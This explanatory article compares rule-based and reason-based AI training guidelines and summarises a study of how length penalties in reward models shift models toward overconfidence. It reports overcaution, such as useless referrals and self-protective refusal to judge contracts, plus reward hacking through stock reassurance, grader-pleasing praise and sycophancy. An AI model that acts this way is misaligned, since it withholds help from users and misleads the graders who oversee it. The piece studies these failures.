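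The January 2026 constitution keeps a few absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic otherwise prefers to explain what it wants and why, so that Claude can handle unforeseen cases. The constitution treats excessive caution, including needless disclaimers, unrequested moral lectures and vague answers, as a real failure even when it seems safe. Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to create training data, including rankings of possible answers. The reasons given in the constitution can therefore influence both the examples a model imitates and the judgments used to reward it.

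Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a developer who trains a model always to recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Anthropic worries that the model could come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the needs of the person it is talking to. It might then protect itself in other situations, for instance by refusing to tell a user which of two contracts is better.

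Anthropic presents this as a risk, not an experimental result. Part of it is plausible given evidence from other models: ChatGPT's mentions of goblins and Llama 2-Chat's medical referrals both spread beyond the settings where they began. But both are surface features, and a crude bonus in the reward could explain their spread without any change in how the model represents its own character.

A stricter test would look for self-protection that shares no wording with the original habit. Researchers could train one model to make useless referrals in emotional conversations and another to make referrals only when they help, then compare how often each withholds a frank judgment about a contract, a diet or a piece of code. If the first model withheld judgment more often, that would support Anthropic's explanation. To test whether reasons help, they could train a third model on the same answers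 as the first, plus an explanation of when a referral is useful.

In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI warns of a related but more general danger, that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Deliberative alignment, a method that trains models to reason about the written policy before answering, helps with this but doesn't completely solve it. The two companies agree that correct answers in training don't guarantee that a model has learned the right lesson, but they differ over how much explicit rules can help.

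### Choosing between a rule and a reason

Rules are easier to check than reasons. A rater can see whether an answer contains a crisis number, and in OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards, AI graders judged short, specific statements more accurately than a whole policy. If raters disagree about a rule, the developer can find the unclear sentence and rewrite it. Reasons leave more to judgment. Two raters who both want to serve the user's interests may disagree about whether a warning does so, and the reward model will learn some mixture of their views.

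A precise rule causes trouble when it covers cases that its author didn't consider. A rater who consistently applies "always recommend professional help" will reward even useless referrals, while one who knows that the rule is meant to get people help they need has grounds to mark those referrals down.

A model can also learn to imitate the reasons in its guidelines as a style, much as Anthropic's 2022 assistant turned friendliness into stock reassurance. For example, a model trained on an essay about judgment could learn to say it has carefully considered the user's situation. A grader would have to check whether the advice fits that situation, which is harder than noticing the claim.

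Each company uses both rules and reasons. OpenAI's test of whether doubt would affect the user's behavior turns a reason into a rule, and Anthropic keeps firm prohibitions for the highest stakes. Which method works better for a particular habit depends on how often the habit is appropriate in the cases the guideline covers. A rule works well for advice to seek immediate help, because that advice is right whenever someone is in imminent danger. A referral is right in only some conversations about feelings, so a guideline that explains its purpose and shows when a referral is and isn't appropriate is less likely to produce one in every conversation.

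### When removing one habit strengthens another

A guideline revision can reduce the feature it targets and still make the assistant worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers correct a reward model for a single unwanted feature, such as length. Because features often occur together and training still reinforces whatever else raises the score, suppressing one feature can push the model toward another.

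The researchers trained an open model with 3 billion parameters, using a reward model that scored its answers. They subtracted a penalty for length, so the new reward was

R_new = R − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They ran the training four times for each value of λ (0, 4 and 8). At λ = 8, a 20-token caveat lowers the reward by 1.6 points, whether or not the doubt is justified. The model therefore keeps the caveat only if it raises the reward model's score by more than 1.6 points.

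| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate. A score of 0.5 on the third measure would mean that stated confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

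Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, and that reward models score the lack of hedging as confidence. This fits the rise in stated confidence, but it doesn't fully explain why the model got more questions wrong. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, and it applied the penalty as a number rather than as a written guideline.

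The researchers distinguish real improvements from substitutions. To tell them apart, a developer has to measure both the quality of the answers and the features that the correction didn't target.

| Quality of the answers | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Substitution |
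| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that testers can't use any score from such a test to reliably tell success from substitution or overcorrection, even if they know the true quality of every answer. They construct four starting models for which a corrected reward gives identical test results but leads to different outcomes after training. The fixed collection doesn't contain the answers that the trained model will learn to write. Developers can tell the outcomes apart by testing those answers and tracking the other features in them.

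The researchers found the same gap in a published correction for length. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on a set of general requests. But when the researchers compared answers to the same request, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter ones, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On school mathematics problems, all five favored longer answers, and for the four strongest, the link between length and reward was stronger than before the correction. With one reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers gave a correct solution 3.6 percentage points less often than before.

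The researchers surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to show that a correction worked without side effects. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Another 12 reported better answers after training but didn't track other features that might have changed.

Evaluations that adjust for length have a similar limitation. Chatbot Arena's controlled ranking and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers to general requests, can stop a model from winning by padding its answers. Neither measures whether the shorter answers have become more confident or flattering. Shortening an answer also doesn't restore what it leaves out, as the medical experiments with written checklists showed.

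Penalizing length could plausibly encourage sycophancy, because agreeing can take fewer words than explaining an objection. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all these posters to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after the researchers controlled for the model and the post. However, sycophancy did not change detectably in their own training experiment.

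Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had its 2025 model Kimi K2 grade some of its own answers against a written rubric. The rubric prohibited opening praise for the user and sentences explaining why the answer was good, which are both easy ways to impress a grader without improving the answer. But it also discouraged answers from qualifying their own claims and rewarded decisiveness, so the developers warned that it could favor confident answers even to ambiguous questions.

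OpenAI's warning against excessive hedging could have the same effect if raters applied it on its own. It appears in a passage about length, separate from the instructions on when to express uncertainty. A rater who remembers only the warning may prefer a short answer that is confident but wrong to a longer one that expresses justified doubt. OpenAI's ranking of outcomes puts confident wrong answers last, but this helps only if the rater can tell that the answer is wrong.
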